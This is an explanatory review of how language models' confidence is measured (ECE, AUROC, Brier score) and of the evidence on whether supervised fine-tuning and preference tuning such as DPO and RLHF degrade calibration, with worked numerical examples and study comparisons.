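# Whether calibration lost through RLHF can be restored

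## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Those probabilities, or any other confidence that comes with an answer, are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right: of all the answers with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Meteorologists were compiling tables of forecasts against outcomes by 1920 (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024, *Smooth ECE*). Calibration matters for language models because anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer or check it needs to know how likely it is to be right.

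*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) sums up the usual finding that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining and that later training with reinforcement learning damages their calibration. Whether it can be repaired depends on what went wrong, and "badly calibrated" can describe quite different faults.

### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

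Suppose the prompt asks "Who was the third president of the United States?" and offers (A) John Adams, (B) Thomas Jefferson and (C) James Monroe, and the logits of the three labels are 2, 3 and 0 (invented numbers). The exponentials are 7.39, 20.09 and 1, which add up to 28.48. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities among the three labels of 0.260 for A, 0.705 for B and 0.035 for C. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant before this calculation, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities without changing their order.

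The logits depend on the model's weights, which developers set in three stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights on a very large body of text so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses the same loss on example responses of the kind an assistant should give.

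Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the language model toward responses with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A model that has gone through SFT and preference tuning is called an aligned model.

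### Three kinds of confidence

The 0.705 for Jefferson is an option probability. The model also puts some probability on tokens outside the list, such as the first word of a full sentence. If B has 0.60 of the whole vocabulary's probability, A has 0.22 and C has 0.03, the remaining 0.15 is on other tokens, and dividing each option's figure by 0.85 gives the option probabilities above. The method depends on the question's format. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues showed the model lettered options before it chose. Without them, the model would split its probability for one answer between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

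The same answer to an open question can often be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The paper uses sampling-based confidence, which means drawing many answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the largest group's share as the confidence. For example, one prompt in Kadavath and colleagues' paper lists five sampled answers to the question of who was the third US president: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington. Jefferson is the most common answer, with two out of five, so the sampling-based confidence is 40%.

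Verbalized confidence is the simplest to obtain, since it only requires asking the model how sure it is. If it writes "95%", the same correct answer has a confidence of 0.705 by option probability, 0.40 by open sampling and 0.95 by verbalized confidence. These values don't contradict each other, because the option probability compares only three names, open sampling also allows Washington as an answer, and the written "95%" is text the model generates token by token, like the rest of its output.

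Different measures of the same model's confidence can differ widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability for the same answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers in small Qwen2.5 models (up to 7 billion parameters) and found a rank correlation of only 0.086.

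Even one kind of confidence can vary greatly with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and computed the probability of its tokens after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. A claim about "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete without the kind of confidence and the prompt.

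### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should be right. Nobody can check this directly for every confidence value, because a finite test will contain perhaps one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.7312. Researchers usually sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 contains such diagrams.

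The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a dramatic-looking gap may rest on a handful of cases. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gaps accordingly:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, |a_k - c_k|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n_k* the number in bin *k*, *a_k* their accuracy and *c_k* their average confidence. Take ten invented answers, with one bin for each level of confidence:

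| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.24. Since every bin is overconfident, this equals the average confidence (0.74) minus the overall accuracy (0.50).

### Why ECE values from different papers do not compare

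Much of the trouble is that researchers use the name ECE for several calculations. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) defines ECE with a squared gap, or at least includes "(squared)" in the definition. For the same ten answers in the table, squaring the gaps gives 0.075. The root-mean-square version, which Kadavath and colleagues report alongside ordinary ECE, is the square root of that, 0.27.

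The choice of bins matters whenever a model is overconfident in one place and underconfident in another, because these errors can cancel within a wide bin. Suppose the two answers at 0.5 had both been right. With three bins the ECE is still 0.24, because a gap of 0.5 counts the same in either direction. With all ten answers in one bin, average confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.04. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, which for a very confident model can put most of the answers into the top bin. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which spreads a crowded region over several bins. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites experiments in which equal-count measures depended less on the number of bins. With equal-width bins, changing the number can have a large effect. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues,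 one confidence signal (a classifier on the model's internal activations) had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

Measured calibration also depends on which probabilities one counts. In the president example, one could score only the top answer, at 0.705, or score all three options as forecasts, two of which are wrong. Counting every option adds many low probabilities for wrong answers, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is often small. Kadavath and colleagues plot all options in their charts but use only the top answer to compute the ECE, so the ECE does not summarize the chart beside it.

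Błasiok and Nakkiran raise a more basic objection, that a tiny change in a model's probabilities can greatly change its ECE. If half of a set of yes/no questions have the answer yes, a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 50% has an ECE of 0. If the model instead gives 50.1% when the answer is yes and 49.9% when it is no, its ECE computed without bins jumps to 0.499, because every forecast of 50.1% precedes a yes and every forecast of 49.9% precedes a no. With bins, the result depends on whether a bin edge falls between the two probabilities.

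SmoothECE, a replacement for binned ECE, has no bin edges. At each level of confidence, it takes a weighted average of the difference between outcome and confidence over all the answers, with weights that fall off smoothly as an answer's confidence gets further from that level. It then averages the absolute values of the results. The width of the smoothing is chosen from the data and ends up proportional to the error itself. On one dataset, ECE with 15 bins gives 0.161 and SmoothECE gives 0.138. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different "Smooth ECE" that uses a fixed width.

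The choice of ECE estimator matters quite a lot for small differences between papers, but for large ones the prompt is probably the bigger concern. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability, changing the estimator moved the difference between the two by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287 on average.

### Discrimination

A model that answers balanced yes/no questions at random and gives every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time. Tian and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. But its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer.

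A calibrated model can still lack discrimination, the ability of its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance, and perfect separation scores 1.

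The five right and five wrong answers in the table above form 25 right-wrong pairs. Each of the three right answers at 0.9 ties with one wrong answer and beats the other four, so it scores 4.5 points. Each of the two right answers at 0.7 loses once, ties twice and wins twice, so it scores 3. The total is 19.5 points out of 25, an AUROC of 0.78. These ten confidences are much too high, but they still carry a fair amount of information about which answers are right. Replacing 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with any other three numbers in the same order would not change the AUROC.

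Calibration and discrimination can also change separately in practice. Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own sampled answers were true, and found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC.

AUROC requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, but graders of free text often start from a similarity score and choose a cut-off. That choice can change which uncertainty measure looks best. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several measures on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to trivia questions. The likelihood of the response looked worse than the other measures with a cut-off below 0.2 and better than all of them with a cut-off above 0.8. "AUC" also does not always mean AUROC. Tian and colleagues use it for the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, where a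 random ordering scores about the model's overall accuracy. Their value of 0.418 for GPT-3.5-turbo on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, therefore does not mean "worse than chance", as it would for an AUROC.

### The Brier score

The Brier score puts both properties into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

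$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here *a* is the overall accuracy, and the split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Reliability is the calibration error with the gaps squared, and zero is best. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the different bins departs from the overall accuracy, and it has a minus sign because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. It equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy as the confidence, so, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, the model's confidence scores do better than that forecaster only if resolution exceeds reliability.

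For the ten answers, reliability is 0.075, resolution is also 0.075 and uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.25. The model that always gives 50% gets 0.25 too, with zero for both reliability and resolution. By this score the two are equally good, but only one of them is easy to improve. Replace each confidence in the table with the accuracy of its bin (0.75, 0.5 and 0) and the Brier score falls to 0.175. The same replacement does nothing for the constant model, whose one bin already has the right number. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) attributes to Siegert a reading of the split in just these terms: reliability is what the score loses for want of recalibration, and resolution is how far the recalibrated forecasts beat a constant one. A mapping that has only the confidence to work with can remove the reliability term but cannot add resolution.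 (It would have to fit the mapping on other answers than the ones it is scored on, which with ten answers would be hopeless.)

Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar result in another experiment, where they trained a classifier on top of a language model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. When they trained it only on trivia, its AUROC on arithmetic was already 0.928, but its Brier score was a poor 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC to 0.987 and cut the Brier score to 0.042. Since the ranking was already good, most of the drop in Brier score presumably came from better calibration.

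Resolution is closely related to AUROC but, unlike AUROC, doesn't depend on the direction of the ranking. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier that is exactly backwards has the maximum possible resolution. Its AUROC is 0, and its reliability term is as bad as it can be.

Separating calibration from resolution changes conclusions about real models. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement among samples, so stated confidence looked better calibrated. But agreement had better resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, like the forecasts of someone who always gives the historical average. The stated scores had apparently been recalibrated first, so their low ECE does not describe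 the numbers the models originally wrote.

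## Does preference tuning make models overconfident, and at which stage?

Aligned models are usually more overconfident than the base models they started from, and several research groups have found that the difference is often large in open models. Which part of the training causes this is less clear. Most studies compare only the base and finished models, so they can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of the preference tuning that follows. The few groups that also looked at the stages in between disagree about the cause.

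### How well calibrated are base models?

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test on Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They took questions from BIG-Bench (a large suite of tasks), MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects) and a few smaller sets. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and the probability of each option was used as the confidence. ECE fell in almost every case as the models got bigger, and usually fell further when the prompt included five worked examples. The large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that language models do badly on. Accuracy and ECE were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks.

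The worked examples came from the same test sets as the questions and, for BIG-Bench, from the same subtask. They presumably show the model what an answer should look like, and perhaps how hard the questions are. Someone asking a single new question has no such examples, so the figures without them are closer to ordinary use.

Calibration also depended on how the answer options were formatted. BIG-Bench does not letter its options by default, so an answer can be several tokens long, and Kadavath and colleagues got their best calibration only after switching to single-token labels.

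Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". The models' accuracy dropped sharply, and their probabilities for that option became much less calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and neither five nor twenty worked examples helped. To use "none of the above" properly, a model has to judge whether each of the other options is right, rather than only weigh a few concrete answers against each other.

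That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model was quite well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near the extremes, when the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true or false. Part of the trouble seems to be a bias against the phrase itself. The replacement also leaves some questions ambiguous, but the researchers thought it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU. When the model had generated the proposed answer itself and the prompt had no worked examples, the probability it gave to "true" was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated.

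"Base models are calibrated" is therefore shorthand for a narrower claim about fairly large models choosing among concrete, lettered options. We can attribute a difference in calibration to alignment training only if we test the aligned model in the same way. Kadavath and colleagues briefly ran this test on RLHF-trained versions of their own models, which looked very badly calibrated until the researchers applied temperature scaling.

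### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The plots compare the probability the model gives to each of the labels A to D, not only its top answer, with how often that label is right. OpenAI calls the pretrained model "highly calibrated" and reports that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

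It is hard to learn much about causes from this. OpenAI states that it fine-tuned the model with RLHF, but it did not disclose the model's size, dataset construction or training method. Outsiders can't tell whether a supervised stage came first or how long each stage lasted. OpenAI also added a second reward to the one from human preferences. It came from classifiers built on GPT-4, which checked whether the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Any of these could have contributed to the loss of calibration.

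The report offers some evidence that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. This evidence is indirect because the calibration plots used different questions. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA improved a lot after RLHF.

### Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Outsiders can run the comparison when a developer publishes both versions of a model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did so in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* for Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of Meta's Llama models, mainly to test a repair that mixes the weights of the two versions. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, with five worked examples in the prompt. The last column, which is not from their paper, adds the aligned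 model's accuracy to its ECE. The sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin, and is otherwise an upper limit on it.

| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Aligned accuracy | Aligned ECE | Aligned accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 0.07 | 14.2% | 0.66 | 80% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 0.02 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 93% |
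| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.33 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 0.04 | 32.8% | 0.47 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 0.06 | 37.7% | 0.19 | 57% |

For the Gemma and Qwen models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, while ECE rose at least fivefold. In the most striking case, Gemma-3-4B, the base model answered 28% of the questions correctly, and its average confidence was within about two points of that. The aligned model answered 30% correctly, with an average confidence of around 94%. Direct measurements support this reading. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma-3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after tuning.

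The aligned Gemma models' ECE falls from 0.66 to 0.48 as model size increases, because the larger models get more questions right and their confidence was already near its maximum. The last column hardly changes from the 4B model upward, so the fall in ECE does not show that the problem shrinks with size. Among the Qwen models, ECE does not fall with size.

Comparing ECE values across tests of different difficulty is risky because a model that is always overconfident can't have an ECE above one minus its accuracy. That limit is 0.70 at 30% accuracy and 0.10 at 90%. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence would therefore look well calibrated on an easy test and very poorly calibrated on MMLU-Pro.

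Hu and colleagues describe the rise in ECE as consistently about tenfold, which is roughly true of the Gemma models but an overstatement for some others. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.06 to 0.19, about three times as high. Some of the base models were also not very well calibrated to begin with. On BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, all three Qwen2.5 base models had an ECE of about 0.10. On GPQA, the 3B base model had 0.18 and its aligned version had 0.35, about double. ECE rose everywhere, but the size of the increase varied a lot with the model family and the test.

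The prompt format could account for some of it. Developers train aligned models on conversations in a chat format, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Hu and colleagues do not state whether they used this format for the aligned models. They write only that the prompts follow the standard configurations of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. If the questions were plain text, the table measures the aligned models in a setting that their later training did not cover. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Kim and Kang's experiments, the probability of the same answer changed greatly with the text before it.

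Prompting probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because aligned models are also overconfident when researchers address them as assistants. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) told each model to reply with a single letter and added a system message for Llama-family models. On 2,000 four-option questions from MMLU and two other sets, ECE was 0.195 for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu (Meta's model, tuned by other developers), 0.156 for Olmo 2 7B and 0.201 for Mistral-7B, all trained with DPO. It was 0.142 for Vicuna-7B, which they class as RLHF-trained. On an easier set of science questions, the four models' ECE ranged from 0.085 to 0.133.

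These ECEs are much lower than Gemma's 0.64, but the three DPO models answered about 62% of the questions correctly, so their ECE could hardly have exceeded 0.38. Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly for their poor calibration. Their results show that aligned models can remain overconfident even with a suitable prompt, but not how common this is.

### Which stage does the damage?

Neither OpenAI's plots nor Hu and colleagues' table can show which stage of post-training harms calibration. Other researchers use "instruction tuning" to mean supervised fine-tuning alone, but Hu and colleagues use it for all of post-training, so their phrase "the calibration cost of instruction tuning" does not refer to the supervised stage in particular.

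Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed one model through the stages, starting with LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it for three epochs (passes through the data) on one of two collections of instructions and responses. Alpaca has 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated from a small set of human-written seed tasks. Thousands of volunteers created OpenAssistant, and the researchers took 11,000 English pairs from it. They sampled both collections down to the same size for a fair comparison, then continued training the Alpaca-tuned model with PPO.

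The researchers measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia sentence, and answering MMLU questions. Supervised fine-tuning generally worsened calibration on all three, and almost always worsened it further with each epoch. Fine-tuning on Alpaca worsened it most. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions, but its calibration then got worse.

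Zhu and colleagues suspect that the variety of the data explains the difference. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters and OpenAssistant's spread out more evenly. They concede that this explanation is mostly intuition. Two datasets are not enough to test it, since Alpaca and OpenAssistant also differ in style and in who wrote them.

PPO then did not significantly worsen calibration, and three epochs of it were no worse than one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLHF has little effect on the calibration of a model that has already been instruction-tuned, and in their summary they say it helps maintain calibration.

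That is more than the experiment can support. The PPO runs used LoRA to save computing power, which means the original weights were frozen and only a small set of added ones was trained. In the same paper, LoRA protected calibration during supervised fine-tuning. Extra epochs with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001, while ordinary fine-tuning made ECE visibly worse. So PPO may have looked harmless because LoRA limited how far it could change the model. Separating the two explanations would require running PPO on all the weights, or comparing it with a supervised stage that also used LoRA.

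The PPO run was also an unusual example of RLHF, because its reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings of responses by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML instead of from human choices. It was a single run on a 7-billion-parameter model that supervised fine-tuning had already made overconfident, so there may have been less calibration left to lose.

Most of the evidence that preference tuning harms calibration comes from DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found the DPO version significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Xiao and colleagues plotted ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and attribute the loss of calibration to preference alignment.

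These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues tested PPO and the others tested DPO, so DPO could harm calibration while light PPO training does not. The supervised stages also differed. Alpaca is small and repetitive, and training on it for three passes may well harm calibration more than a longer and more varied supervised stage. In *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on questions about images, fine-tuning without preference tuning improved calibration more often than it harmed it. The study is only a loose guide to text models, because it tested models that also take images and fine-tuning raised their accuracy along with their confidence. But it suggests that supervised fine-tuning has no fixed effect on calibration.

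The studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token, which on two of their tasks was not an answer to a question. Nakkiran and colleagues used sampling-based confidence, so a change in how a model words its answers would not count against it. Supervised fine-tuning is meant to change the wording of responses, so it could look worse on Zhu and colleagues' next-token task than on questions the model answers in its own words.

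On balance, the evidence that DPO makes models overconfident is reasonably strong. The harm from supervised fine-tuning seems to depend on the data and on how long training lasts. The effect of PPO is the least certain. Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models and GPT-4 both became badly calibrated, which makes it hard to believe that RLHF is harmless in general, but neither study measured calibration after supervised fine-tuning alone. None of these groups ran PPO and DPO on all the weights of the same supervised model, with the same preference data, and measured the results in the same way.

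### Models that seem to escape

Xiao and colleagues left Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B out of their experiments because Meta does not offer clear versions for each of the three stages, and because the model "shows decent calibration performance" in their tests. They give no figure and do not say whether they tested the base or the instruct version. If it was the base version, its decent calibration needs no explanation, because that version has had no preference tuning.

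If it was the instruct version, Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that it only partly avoided the loss of calibration. Its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.03 to 0.20 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 0.06 to 0.32 on GPQA. The MMLU-Pro figure of 0.19 is the lowest among their eight aligned models, so Meta's tuning seems to have done less harm than Google's or Alibaba's. Xiao and colleagues also used easier four-option questions, which would leave less room for a large error.

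Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, which started from the same base model, was poorly calibrated. If they did test Meta's instruct version, two developers trained the same base model and got different degrees of overconfidence, which would mean that the details of post-training matter a good deal.

GPT-4 itself is another partial exception. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared it with the older GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale.

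This is consistent with OpenAI's plots. If 93% of the answers in a group are right, overconfidence there can't exceed 7 percentage points, even for a model that is always certain. GPT-4 knew more medicine than GPT-3.5, and that alone would bring its accuracy closer to a high confidence, as happened with the larger Gemma models. The comparison also includes no base model, so it can't show what post-training did to either GPT model. It does show that an aligned model's high confidence can be nearly right on questions it is good at, which is useful for a doctor checking answers to know.

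### What outsiders can measure in closed models

Much of this evidence is old for this field. Hu and colleagues' Gemma-3 figures are among the more recent before-and-after measurements, and the largest model in their table has 27 billion parameters. Applying the pattern to the much larger closed models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

Outsiders can usually test only the released version of a closed model. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, using a confidence score based on how consistent the model's answers are. The model was clearly miscalibrated, with 54% accuracy and an ECE of 0.29, but its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUC 0.75).

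Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of GPT-4.1-mini's 0.29 error came from preference tuning, because there is no figure for the model before post-training. The 0.29 falls between the errors of Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma models in the table, but the comparison is rough because consistency is a different kind of confidence from the one Hu and colleagues measured. Knowing the training recipe would help less than having the base model, because the same broad recipe seems to have left Llama and Gemma with very different errors.

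Developers may also combine preference tuning with other training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which could improve or worsen calibration. Tests of the finished model measure only the combined effect. When a provider hides token probabilities, outsiders have to rely on repeated samples or the model's stated confidence, and neither can be compared directly with the option probabilities in OpenAI's two plots.

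## Why would pretraining produce calibration and preference tuning remove it?

Pretraining scores a model's probabilities, and the model scores best when they match how often each continuation occurs. Preference tuning scores the model's responses, so the model does best by producing the top-scoring response every time. This difference explains much of the overconfidence of aligned models, but not all of it, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and still makes some models overconfident.

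### Why log loss rewards calibration

Suppose a base model gives 70% to its preferred answer on many two-option questions and is right on 60% of them. The log loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This is 0.357 when the preferred answer is right and 1.204 when it is wrong, so the average loss is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696. If the model gives 60% instead, the average falls to 0.673, which is lower than at any other probability. At 99% the average rises to 1.85, because the loss is 4.6 on each question the model gets wrong.

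Log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. Pretraining minimizes log loss over an enormous amount of text, so long training should correct a consistent ten-point error on a recognizable kind of question, because doing so lowers the loss.

That reasoning is enough when the whole answer is a single token, such as the label B. But the answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and the loss, which applies to each token in turn, has no term for the total probability of all the strings that mean "Paris". It isn't obvious that this total should be calibrated too.

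### From tokens to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues tried to explain why pretrained models are often calibrated. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, and used another language model to help group the answers to factual questions. They counted the model being tested as right if the largest group matched the reference answer.

Their theory starts from the same example, in which the largest group has 70% of the probability and is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in that group by 0.643 lowers the group's total to 0.45, while the other answers stay at 0.30. After rescaling, the group has 0.60 and the rest have 0.40. The different wordings within the group keep their relative probabilities, so only the shift between groups changes the loss, and it lowers the loss by the same 0.023 per question as before.

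A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)\right] \text{ for every } \tau, \quad \text{where } p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c(x))\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ in largest group}]}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the reference answer, *z* any string the model could produce and *c(x)* the model's confidence. The function *τ* assigns an adjustment between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. In the example, *τ*(0.7) is −0.44, since *e* to that power is 0.643. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's sampling-based confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if this inequality holds on that set. The theorem covers any model and any way of grouping answers, and a more general version covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

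Applying the theorem to real base models takes two more steps, both only partly supported. One is the assumption that pretraining leaves a base model close to optimal, in the sense that no adjustment it could easily learn would lower its loss much. An earlier theorem supports this by showing that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from them.

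The other step is to show that these particular adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, before any answer exists. It can do this if the network can already work out, from the question alone, what share of its answers will have each meaning. It does not need to work out which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from these shares. That training finds such a circuit is still a conjecture.

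The argument also holds only if the test questions resemble the pretraining text. Poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, would therefore be consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' account.

### Over 650 evaluations

The experiments covered base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples, all answered with a word or phrase, all with a full sentence, or all with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

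Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the probabilities that models assigned to answer options became better calibrated as model size increased. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

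Chain of thought made base models underconfident on maths. On the easier maths set, their most common final answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of attempts reached it. If 20 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 30 scatter over different mistakes, the confidence is 40%, while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%. Raising the probability of the right answer would reduce the loss, but the model would have to favor chains that end in that answer before working it out, which it can't do on problems hard enough to need chain of thought. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on the easier maths set when they reasoned step by step, but overconfident on the harder one. So for answers that follow long reasoning, later training doesn't start from a well-calibrated base model.

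Nakkiran and colleagues tested this part of their theory more directly with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained a small LoRA add-on for each model to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Where the add-on did this well, the model was well calibrated. The evidence is suggestive but thin, with fifteen points from one model family on one set of maths problems. Most of the badly calibrated points are chain-of-thought runs, so the result largely repeats the comparison between styles.

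Their Mistral-7B results fit the theory's emphasis on the loss, since only the miscalibrated DPO version had trained on anything other than log loss. They show the comparison only in a chart, without exact numbers. The theory gives a reason to expect calibration under log loss and none under other losses, but it doesn't imply that DPO must harm calibration.

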